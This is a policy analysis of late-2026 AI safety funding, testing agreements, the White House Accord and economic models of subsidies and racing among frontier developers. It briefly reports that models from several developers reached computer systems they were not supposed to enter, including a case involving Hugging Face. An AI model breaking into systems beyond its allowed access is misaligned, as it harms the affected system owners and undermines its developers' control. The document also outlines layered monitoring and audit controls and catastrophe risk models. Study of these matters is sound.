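In October 2026, a few days before its annual Budget, the British government announced about £600 million ($800 million) for AI, mostly to defend against threats to health and security. The table groups the items listed in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026).

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab | £165 million |
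| Cyber defence | £130 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Investment in British companies using AI in robotics, autonomous systems and manufacturing | £60 million |
| AI research and procurement contracts | £60 million |
| Regional projects, economic research, a chip design academy and a prize | £86 million |

The total is £621 million, of which £415 million goes to security, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). But only the £120 million for the Institute is clearly for safety research. The biosecurity and cyber money helps the country withstand attacks, whether or not they involve AI.

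The Institute's new funding is worth about $160 million. That is little more than 1 percent of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, which Reuters put at more than $12 billion.

None of the listed items is a payment to a frontier developer for safety research. Instead, the developers are providing support. OpenAI will give the Biosecurity Lab £100 million in computing and credits (prepaid use of its models). Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical help (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). Google DeepMind will join research projects and may provide access to its models.

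The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives a headline figure of "up to £300mn", which adds these gifts to the government's own £100 million. OpenAI's credits are less useful to the lab than the same amount in cash, because it can spend them only on OpenAI's products, at OpenAI's prices. A company also gives up only what its credits cost to honour. For £100 million of credits, that might be £40 million (an invented figure), or less if the machines would otherwise have stood idle.

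Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI, made a similar offer earlier in October. It promised British safety researchers computing worth $250 million over five years. The recipients, including groups led by Oxford University and University College London, will study the safety of AI agents and the security of openly available models. British cloud companies are to supply the computing, but Nvidia had not settled which companies or on what terms, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026).

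These gifts are generous, but they also serve the companies' business interests. Researchers who build their tools around one company's models may keep buying them after the credits run out, and a company that may soon face new laws has reason to stay on good terms with the government. As announced, none of the gifts requires a developer to test a model, report an incident or delay a release. They are cooperation only in a loose sense, and are weak evidence of whether the same companies would accept a safety requirement.

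Public money may have mattered modestly, since the companies could not have given credits to a lab that did not exist. But ministers may have founded the lab because two companies had already offered to supply it.

### What the AI Security Institute can test

The Institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. It tests the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It needs the developers' agreement to do this, because no British law requires them to hand over a model. It also has no power to stop a release.

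Money and staff did not secure this access immediately. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models. In April 2024, Politico reported that several of them had still not given the Institute access to models before release. Later that year, the Institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release.

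The Institute's access has since deepened. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had given the Institute unreleased versions of its safeguards and a model without the usual refusals. The Institute's staff sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Neither side had to pay the other, because OpenAI got skilled testers at taxpayers' expense, which is a small subsidy in kind, and the Institute got a close look at the system.

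Under such an arrangement the developer still decides which version the testers see, how early and for how long. This control threatens the Institute's independence more than the October gifts, which go to the new lab and to universities. A developer annoyed by a critical finding could legally give the Institute three days with its next model instead of three weeks. A legal right of access would prevent that, but another £120 million would not.

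The Biosecurity Lab depends more on its donors. At face value, two-thirds of its announced resources could come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its first tasks are to find new biological threats early and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments, and neither requires it to judge the donors' models. But if ministers later ask it whether the newest Claude model could help someone build a biological weapon, the lab will be assessing a product of Anthropic, one of its main suppliers.

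Nvidia's gift creates a milder conflict of interest. If researchers concluded that developers should train fewer large models, following their advice would reduce sales for the company that supplies their computing.

The terms of the gifts could reduce these risks. The companies could commit the credits for a fixed number of years, with no right to withdraw them, and agree to let researchers publish without their approval. The lab also needs enough cash to switch to another supplier. The announcement left much of this open. It named no director, site or start date, as Stan reports, and gave no period over which the government would spend its £100 million.

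### Thirty days instead of ninety

American developers have also agreed to early testing. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for any developer to give the government access to its most powerful models for up to 30 days before release.

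An earlier draft of the order proposed a period of 90 days. Trump delayed signing it after the industry objected, according to an adviser quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, and the final order shortened the period to 30 days.

The change gives a rough idea of what a stricter condition might have cost. The hypothetical developer described earlier, which loses $20 million for each day of delay, would lose $1.2 billion over sixty more days. A government that insisted on those days would have to offer something of similar value or compel the developer to accept them. A real developer would lose less, because it can prepare a launch while officials run their tests. Still, the government got its agreement by asking for fewer days, and it didn't offer money for the other sixty.

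Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, welcomed the order as a step in the right direction. He told CGTN (2026) that voluntary frameworks are not enough and that the government needs the power to block systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes in detail.

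At the bottom layer, controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. They should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other computer systems. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that staff fix any faults. An independent outside auditor also assesses the controls. At the top, a committee of independent board members receives reports from everyone below.

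The original text had no penalties or dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on some dates, listed here from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model safety team | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
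| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have a board committee review compliance | End of January 2027 |

The last promise is worded more weakly than the others. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says each company "will aim to" have the committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline in the table before anyone outside it had reached a conclusion about its models.

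The Accord came with no public money, as far as anyone has reported. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

The companies may have hoped for freedom from binding rules rather than money. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump promised on the same day that the government would not limit AI development. Freedom from binding rules could be worth billions to a frontier developer. But Trump opposed such rules before any company signed, so it is hard to say that the companies got this freedom in return for signing.

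The companies also played a large part in writing the terms. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, conceived the agreement after talking to the Speaker of the House of Representatives at a state dinner, according to Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, and Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. He then circulated a draft. Companies rarely propose duties that would burden them much, and these duties look light. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps, or had promised to. No clause requires a developer to delay a release or to meet a minimum safety standard set by someone else.

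Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch at which the others agreed to the Accord, but did not sign. Their refusal doesn't necessarily mean the terms were a real burden, since Microsoft had agreed in May to let officials test its models, which is probably more intrusive than hiring an auditor. Neither company suffered any visible loss by staying out. With no reward or penalty attached to the decision, each company's choice depended on its own view of the publicity.

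The Accord resembles the mutual agreement described earlier, in which each developer accepts a requirement because its rivals do too. Six competitors signed together, so none had to fear being the only one with an auditor. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. But the Accord has no way to check that each signatory complies. Each company chooses its own auditor, and an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

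Public money could help with that at little cost. As an invented example, if a thorough audit took 40 specialists a year to complete, at $500,000 each, it would cost $20 million per company, or $120 million for all six. That is less than Britain is adding to its Institute's budget. If the government chose and paid the auditors, they would no longer depend on the companies they were judging. Many companies would resist having to accept auditors they had not chosen, but the offer would at least test whether they wanted independent scrutiny.

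### A promise of computing that nobody could enforce

The best-known safety promise by a single developer also involved no public money. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. According to Arbel, the team received only 1 or 2 percent. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. One, Jan Leike, complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power.

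OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, because the 20 percent applied to the computing it had in 2023. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company's computing triples every year, providing 1, 3, 9 and 27 units over four years, or 40 in all. A fifth of the first year's computing is 0.2 units a year, or 0.8 over the four years. The company could therefore keep this promise by devoting 2 percent of its total computing to safety. Growth would not excuse a shortfall in the first year, though, when the promised share was still close to a fifth of the total.

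OpenAI had made its promise to the public, which had no contract to enforce and could not see how the company allocated its machines. Public funding could have provided both a contract and a way to check. A government could have paid for part of the safety team's computing each quarter, after an auditor confirmed from the machines' records that the team had used it. The auditor would also have had to check that the team wasn't using machines assigned to safety for product experiments.

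The episode also suggests that governments cannot always rely on a company's concern for its public image. That concern may have led OpenAI to make the promise, but it was not enough to make the company keep it.

### When the government wanted fewer limits

The clearest case of a government using public spending to change an AI developer's rules was an attempt to loosen them. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and threatened to cancel the contract and label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain.

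Anthropic refused in late February. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department applied the label. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. An appeals court in Washington later declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

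The department argued that elected governments and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier should not have a veto. It also denied wanting to use the models for either purpose. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible.

The contract alone gave the department little leverage. Even if Anthropic had earned the full $200 million in one year, that would have been less than 2 percent of its operating expenses. The label was a greater threat, because defence contractors would have had to stop using Anthropic's models in their military work. In the earlier formula, the payment *s* was small and the penalty *t* was large. Anthropic still refused. It may have expected the courts to reduce the penalty, or feared that it would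 lose more by giving way, through the departure of staff and customers, than by refusing.

Public money can still influence developers. OpenAI accepted the language on lawful use, although it said its agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. A government with several possible suppliers does not have to persuade each one. It can buy from the company whose terms suit it best, and the other companies will see which terms it chose.

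This weakens the case for conditional funding in one respect. One administration can use contracts, credits or free computing to persuade a developer to accept outside testing, and the next can use them to make it drop a limit. A developer that pays for its safety research out of its own revenue is harder to push in either direction. A law that set out the permitted conditions in advance would reduce the danger. The duties that Congress wrote into the CHIPS Act, for example, survived when officials rewrote Intel's award.

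### Why did the companies cooperate?

The threat of legislation may have produced these agreements if money did not. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier developers, which the publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law.

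The three proposals are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

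A developer may have reason to sign the Accord even if it thinks such a law is unlikely. Suppose it expects the law to cost it $2 billion and the Accord to cost it $20 million. Signing is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the law by more than one percentage point. This would explain why companies accept mild duties, and also why the duties are mild, since they only need to be strong enough to make a law seem less urgent.

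In September, though, the threat of legislation was not very strong. Duball explains that Congress was at an impasse and the president opposed new rules. The Accord itself says that it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. If signing was meant to head off legislation, at least two of the signatories still did not rule it out. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was a start, Duball writes, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the same, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

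Concern about reputation fits the timing of the Accord better. In the months before it, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed cases in which their models reached computer systems they were not supposed to enter. The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over it. The Accord calls for companies to ensure that their models do not hack other systems, which suggests that the signatories had those incidents in mind.

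The sums at stake for investors are also far larger than any public programme. Anthropic's draft share prospectus pointed to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking $30 billion of private money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, as Basu reports. If doubts about safety took 1 percent off a $2 trillion valuation, shareholders would lose $20 billion, about 25 times the whole British package.

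The day before the Accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, without a government subsidy or order. This probably cost it more than anything in the Accord will. But Duball also recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face incident and that executives had not acted on them. A company that fears for its reputation may neglect a problem until the public learns of it.

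The best explanation for the testing agreements is that developers benefit from government expertise. Officials know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company cannot legally find out for itself, and government testers find faults before customers or criminals do. Public money plausibly matters because it pays for these experts, even though developers never receive it. Britain's experience in 2023 and 2024 suggests that funding may not bring quick results, since access came well after the money.

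The case for paying companies directly to cooperate is the weakest of these, mainly because no government has tried it with a frontier developer. Without payment, companies have mostly agreed to things that cost them little, such as hiring an auditor, lending a model for 30 days or donating credits. They might accept a more expensive commitment in return for $1.9 billion, but a government would waste its money if it paid for what it can already get free.

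### What a fair test would need

A fair test of whether public money matters would begin with a requirement that developers now refuse, such as 30 more days of outside testing before each major release. Officials would offer money for accepting it in some cases but not others, while keeping laws, publicity and official help the same in all cases. Someone other than the developer would have to check that the testing took place.

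There are too few developers to divide into two groups, but the government could draw lots to decide which releases receive an offer of payment. Suppose 12 developers each release four major models over two years, and the government offers $50 million per release for extra testing on 24 of the 48 releases. The programme would cost at most $1.2 billion. Suppose developers then accept the testing for 14 of the releases with an offer and 7 of those without. If payment had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur in about one trial in 25. That is decent evidence, though weaker than it looks, because a company's four decisions are unlikely to be independent. If payment raised acceptance only from 7 releases to 10, the difference could easily be due to chance.

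Developers would also know about the trial. A developer that would otherwise have accepted the extra testing without payment might refuse it, hoping to be offered payment for its next model. This would make payment seem more effective than it is.

Economists have a method for discouraging such bluffing, under which a developer does best by stating its true cost. Each developer states the lowest payment it would accept, and the government then draws a price at random. If the price is at least as high as the stated figure, the developer receives the price and must comply. If it is lower, there is no deal. Suppose the requirement would cost a developer $500 million. If it claims $800 million and the government draws $600 million, it misses a profit of $100 million. If it claims $300 million and the government draws $400 million, it has to comply at a loss of $100 million.

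With this method, a government would learn the price of each requirement before committing to a large programme. However, it has to be ready to pay the prices it draws, and a developer may still be willing to lose $100 million to make safety look expensive if it expects its answer to shape the next ten years of policy.

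## Does subsidising some developers make AI development safer?

A subsidy for one developer also changes what its rivals do. They may cut corners on safety to keep up, or fall so far behind that they stop trying. The evidence comes from mathematical models because there is no real case to study.

### What happens when computing gets cheaper

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager imagine developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Call the two amounts *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ. A developer's performance is

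*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

and its safety is

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ).

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The powers α and β set how fast performance grows with computing. If a power is 0.5, for example, the developer has to quadruple its computing to double its performance.

The *safety-performance trade-off*, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety. If θ is zero, performance doesn't affect safety, and if θ is negative, systems that perform better are easier to keep safe. Driverless cars may have a low θ, because few people would buy a fast car that crashes.

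The safety figure *s* is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. If *s* is 4, the odds are 4 to 1, which is an 80 percent chance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so with two such developers the chance of avoiding one is 64 percent. Each developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and everyone suffers a loss if there is one.

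Substituting the first formula into the second gives

*s* = *A* × *B*^(−θ) × *X*ₛ^α × *X*ₚ^(−θβ).

If a subsidy lets a developer double its computing for both safety and performance, the extra safety work multiplies *s* by 2^α and the extra performance multiplies it by 2^(−θβ). Together they multiply it by 2^(α−θβ). The table applies this to two developers that each start at invented odds of 4 to 1, with α and β at 0.5.

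| Trade-off, θ | Doubling all computing multiplies *s* by | New odds for each developer | Chance that both avoid a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 4.8 to 1 | 68 percent |
| 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 64 percent |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 to 1 | 55 percent |

In the bottom row, each developer does twice as much safety work as before, yet the world is more dangerous. A developer could avoid this by putting a larger share of its computing into safety. When θ is 2, doubling the computing used for performance halves safety, so the developer would have to quadruple its safety computing to restore the original level. Competing developers don't shift that far towards safety on their own. The model's first main finding is that when developers are identical, cheaper computing for all of them makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller.

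Nobody has a good estimate of θ. Experiments support the formula for performance fairly well, but the evidence that safety follows a similar formula comes from only a few benchmarks. The paper cites research from 2022 in which helpful and harmless language models scaled similarly, which would make cheap computing look beneficial. But a model that declines to insult people may not stay under control once it is better at research than its makers. θ could easily be low for everyday faults and high for catastrophes.

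### Small and large subsidies for one developer

The second finding is that subsidising just one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, if the subsidy is large enough and a disaster would harm developers beyond losing them the prize. A smaller subsidy may make a disaster more likely, unless θ is fairly low.

If a developer's chance of winning the race is *q*, improving its performance by 1 percent raises that chance by about *q* × (1 − *q*) percentage points. With two developers, the gain is the same whichever one improves.

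| Chances of winning | Gain from 1 percent more performance |
|---|---|
| 50 and 50 percent | 0.25 percentage points |
| 60 and 40 percent | 0.24 percentage points |
| 90 and 10 percent | 0.09 percentage points |
| 99 and 1 percent | 0.01 percentage points |

A subsidy that moves the race from the first row to the second hardly weakens the pressure on either developer, but it gives the recipient more computing, and the recipient uses some of it to improve performance. If θ is high, the added danger outweighs the added safety work. In the last row the race is practically over, so the leader gains almost nothing from further performance and can use its cheap computing for safety.

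This finding assumes that developers want performance only in order to win. It would no longer strictly hold if a developer wanted advanced AI as soon as possible for its own sake, because that developer would keep pushing for performance after its rivals had dropped out.

A subsidy large enough to settle who wins the AI race, such as one that made computing almost free for one frontier developer, would probably cost tens of billions of dollars a year at OpenAI's rate of spending. The government would also have created a dominant company. A grant of a few hundred million dollars would be too small to affect the race much in either direction. The risky subsidies are those in between, which are large enough to speed up the recipient but too small to settle who wins.

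### Why helping the careful developer can backfire

A government that can't afford to determine who wins the race still has to decide which developer to subsidise, if any. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, the most careful developer is often the wrong choice, even though it is the obvious one.

Suppose the prize is worth $10 billion, and a disaster would wipe it out and cost each of two developers a further $2 billion (both figures are invented). In an even race, each developer expects to win $5 billion, so it would lose $7 billion in a disaster. If a subsidy to one developer cuts the other's chance of winning to 10 percent, the other has only $3 billion to lose. It can still cause a disaster, but it now has less than half as much reason to prevent one.

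How strongly the unsubsidised developer reacts depends on how much it worries about disasters. A less worried developer responds to competition mostly by cutting back on safety. If the government subsidises its more careful rival, it cuts safety to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to make up for the loss. But if the government subsidises the less careful developer, that developer gains a lead and is under slightly less pressure to cut safety, while the careful one doesn't cut its safety work much in response. In one of the paper's examples, one developer expects a disaster to be twice as costly as the other does, and subsidising the less worried one is safer at every value of θ.

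A developer can also count as careful because it believes safety is hard to achieve. In another example, the careful developer correctly estimates *A* at 10, while the other overestimates it and so thinks safety is easier to achieve than it is. Subsidising the overconfident developer may be safer if it is only somewhat overconfident, but if it thinks safety is trivial, subsidising the careful developer is always better.

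The answers also depend on whether any developer can cause a disaster or only the one that wins the race.

| Difference between the developers | Any developer can cause a disaster | Only the winner can cause one |
|---|---|---|
| One gets more performance from the same computing | Help the less productive one if θ is low and the more productive one if θ is high | Help the more productive one, unless θ is below −1 |
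| One believes safety is much harder to achieve | No general rule | Help the one that believes it is hard |
| One expects a disaster to cost it more | Help the other one if θ is low; otherwise it depends | Much the same, with some exceptions when θ is near zero |

The table compares subsidies only with each other, but giving none may be better than any of them. In an example where one developer is twice as productive as the other and the government can halve the price of computing for either or both, subsidising neither is safest when θ is high.

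Only the rule about doubling inputs has an exact derivation. The other findings are patterns in computed results. The equations are too complicated to solve in general, so Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager used a program that starts with a guess at each developer's choices, calculates the best reply to them, and repeats until no developer would change its choices. They ran it for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in all of them. There could be exceptions among the combinations they did not try, though they concentrated on values that seemed realistic.

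### More developers, more danger

Subsidies can also change how many developers there are. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

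When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose, for illustration, that the winner gains 100 if all goes well, a catastrophe costs every firm 300 whether it took part or not, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, and a loser's is −0.3 × 300 = −90. Everyone would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects a rival to build it is still 70 better off winning than losing.

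*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model, in which competition can force firms to deploy AGI as fast as possible even though they expect to be worse off for it. Well-designed liability can restrain them because it falls on the firm that deploys, while making the shared catastrophe worse does not. In the invented example, a developer would prefer to lose the race if winning meant an expected liability of more than 70.

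Subsidies give firms extra resources, which always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources make a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives, because firms that expect to gain from AGI can spend on safety as well as speed. Above it, they make a catastrophe more likely. Dziuda, one of the three economists, told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, that the best policy may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

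In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by contrast, the effect of cheap computing for everyone depends on how hard it is to keep capable systems safe. A government that wanted to subsidise computing would have to know both the size of this trade-off between capability and safety and the critical number of firms, and it knows neither. Six companies signed the White House Accord, and that could be above or below the critical number.

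### Safer work, faster racing

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to attach realistic numbers to the race, which neither of the earlier models does. In Gan's model, three developers go through a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes half its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. At that pace, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes these two figures, the model's starting point, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

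More time makes development safer in this model because safety knowledge builds up month by month. A year of safety research at the normal rate makes every later stage about 64 percent less dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that developers that race have less time to study systems at each level of ability before more capable ones replace them.

A developer that slows down gets only part of this benefit and pays a price. Gan measures danger by adding up the risk in each month, so that a total of 0.01 means roughly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and a total of 1.39 means 75 percent. A racing developer will accept another month of delay only if it lowers that total by at least

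*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

*N*, the number of developers, is 3. The monthly discount rate *r*, the cost of waiting for profits, is 0.25 percent. κ is how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize as a share of everything the industry stands to gain (0.5). The first term is 0.75 percent, three times the discount rate, because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The second term, which reflects the incentive to win the prize, is 7.5 percent, so the total is about 8.3 percent. The threshold for a rule that slowed all three developers together would be only 0.25 percent, because none would fall behind the others.

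Gan then raises every developer's safety share while leaving each free to choose its speed.

| Computing spent on safety | Computing spent on capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common limit on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 5.8 percent |
| 10 percent | 58.9 percent | 67.5 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 25 percent | 75 percent | 53.6 percent | 4.1 percent |

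Five times as much safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points. By Gan's formulas, the risk would fall further, to about 46 percent, if developers kept to their old pace, with capability research at half of all computing. But developers speed up, because another month of delay reduces the danger less once safety work has removed some of it.

The developers speed up as far as they can, putting 25 percent of their computing into safety and 75 percent into research, which leaves none for customers. This is unrealistic, because the model leaves out income from customers during the takeoff period, which a real company would need to pay for its computers. The true rebound would probably be smaller. But even with no rebound, the risk would be about 46 percent, more than ten times the figure under a common limit.

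Gan also assumes that safety work has strongly diminishing returns. Half of the learning happens without any dedicated computing, and a developer must quadruple its safety computing to double the other half. Five times the computing therefore speeds up learning by only 62 percent. If extra money speeds up safety research more than that, an earmarked subsidy would do more good than the table suggests.

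The common limit is far stricter than anything governments have discussed. It cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of computing and lengthens the period from 18 months to 69. If the limit may extend the period by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent, still slightly lower than when safety work is quintupled in a free race.

If liability made each developer in the model bear the full danger of its own research, but developers still competed for the prize, research would fall to 3.1 percent of computing and the chance of catastrophe to 33 percent. A law could approach this only if it made developers pay for catastrophes that would bankrupt them.

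Because many people would find a 75 percent chance of catastrophe implausible, Gan repeats the main calculations with a 25 percent chance at full speed.

| | Higher-risk case | Lower-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe when racing | 75 percent | 25 percent |
| Chance under a common limit | 5.8 percent | 3.8 percent |
| Capability research under a common limit | 0.06 percent of computing | 0.72 percent |
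| Reduction in danger that a racing developer demands for a month's delay | 8.3 percent | 1.7 percent |

Racing is still much more dangerous than a common limit, but the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Competition for the prize also accounts for less of the gap, falling from 65 percent in the higher-risk case to 44 percent in the lower one, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. The rest comes from developers ignoring the danger they impose on each other, which liability can address. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. His method doesn't work below about 12 percent, because no value of κ makes developers choose to spend half their computing on research.

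### Public research and the Accord in Gan's model

Public grants seem more likely to make safety research more productive than to raise every developer's safety share fivefold. For instance, a university might discover a method that all developers could use. Gan does not model grants, but he varies how much developers learn from each month of safety work.

If developers learn 25 percent more about safety, the chance of catastrophe at the original speed falls from 75 to 63 percent. Developers then raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing, which brings the risk back up to 66 percent. If they learn twice as much, the risk falls to 32 percent at the original speed, then rises to 44 percent when they speed up. In all the cases Gan reports, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. About two-thirds or more of the benefit remains, which is a fairly good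 result for public funding of safety knowledge.

Other models give more optimistic results. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh found that faster safety research can make two companies more willing to hold back. Their result differs from Gan's because the danger in their model disappears completely once safety research catches up, so a company that waits can reach a safe position and stay there. In Gan's model, safety research only reduces the danger, and each developer picks one research share and keeps it for the whole race, so it cannot respond to a rival slowing down by slowing down too.

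Gan concludes from his results that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each developer would gain as much as before from moving faster. The Accord's audits could reduce the danger by getting companies to do more safety work, but even the fivefold increase would leave the risk at 53.6 percent in the higher-risk case. Writing the four layers of control into law would make them binding, but each company could still choose its speed.

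This reading is right about the text of the Accord but may underrate audits. An auditor's finding can stop a release, which delays the product. Gan acknowledges that his model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work. Still, a company that delays one product can continue research on the next, and that research is the part of the race his model describes.

The condition attached to a subsidy may matter more than the amount. A subsidy that requires more safety work leaves the incentive to race intact. Requiring every recipient to slow down would reduce that incentive, but the subsidy would have to cover every serious competitor and would cost far more than funding an audit.

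### Would a cautious public developer help?

A government could also build advanced AI itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public developer that puts safety before speed can improve the outcome in some circumstances. It might reach AGI first, and more safely. Private firms would also have a reason to be more careful, much as they would if a competitor credibly promised to slow down.

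The proposal seems to conflict with the finding that more competitors mean more danger. The two are compatible only if the public developer really is cautious, and it would be under constant pressure to become less so. A minister who had spent billions on a national AI project would find it hard to explain why a private company was ahead, especially a Chinese one.

Gan's model has no public developer, but two of its results suggest how one might affect safety. If one of the three developers cuts its research to the level of the common limit, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A government that took over one developer and ran it very cautiously might have roughly this effect. If a fourth developer joins and races like the others, the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. A public project that began cautiously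 and then joined the race could be closer to this second case.

The 57 percent is only 27 percent of the improvement that a common limit would bring. Rivals also might not slow down at all. In Gan's model, when one of three developers slows slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would have without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

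Cost is another obstacle. Training one frontier model may cost several times as much as the whole research programme that RAND examined. A much cheaper public developer would not be a serious competitor, so private firms would have little reason to respond to it. UChicago Harris says that Switzerland is advancing a similar approach. In 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open language model that was useful to researchers but was never a contender for AGI. A project of that size could produce safety knowledge and train specialists, but it would not change the pace of the race.

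### A winner that takes most of the prize

All these results depend on how much a developer gains by coming first. Developers will take great risks if a lead of a few months brings lasting dominance, but they have less reason to if customers can easily switch to a better model next year.

Gan's figures depend heavily on how much a lead is assumed to improve a developer's odds. If the improvement is half as large, developers spend 8 percent of their computing on capability research instead of 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. That is a larger reduction than quintupling safety work achieves. If the improvement is twice as large, capability research rises to 95 percent of computing and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent.

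RAND treats how long a lead in AI lasts as an open question. It warns that a government that misjudges the answer may overreact to a lead that would soon have disappeared, or fail to notice one that is becoming permanent. If leads are short-lived, a subsidy meant to settle the race would waste money, because the government would have to keep the subsidised developer ahead indefinitely.

Developers may even prefer to release second. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms choose to release a new AI product. If releasing first is an advantage, firms release too early, and this is more likely when their systems are very similar. Otherwise, firms may wait for a rival to discover the problems. A subsidy for early release would then be useful, because other firms learn from the first firm's mistakes. Under the more familiar assumption that releasing first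 is an advantage, the same subsidy would make a race to the bottom worse.

Governments can also change the size of the prize. A government that divided its contracts among several developers, or made it easy for customers to move their data from one to another, would make a short lead less valuable. This could reduce the pressure to cut corners without requiring anyone to measure safety.

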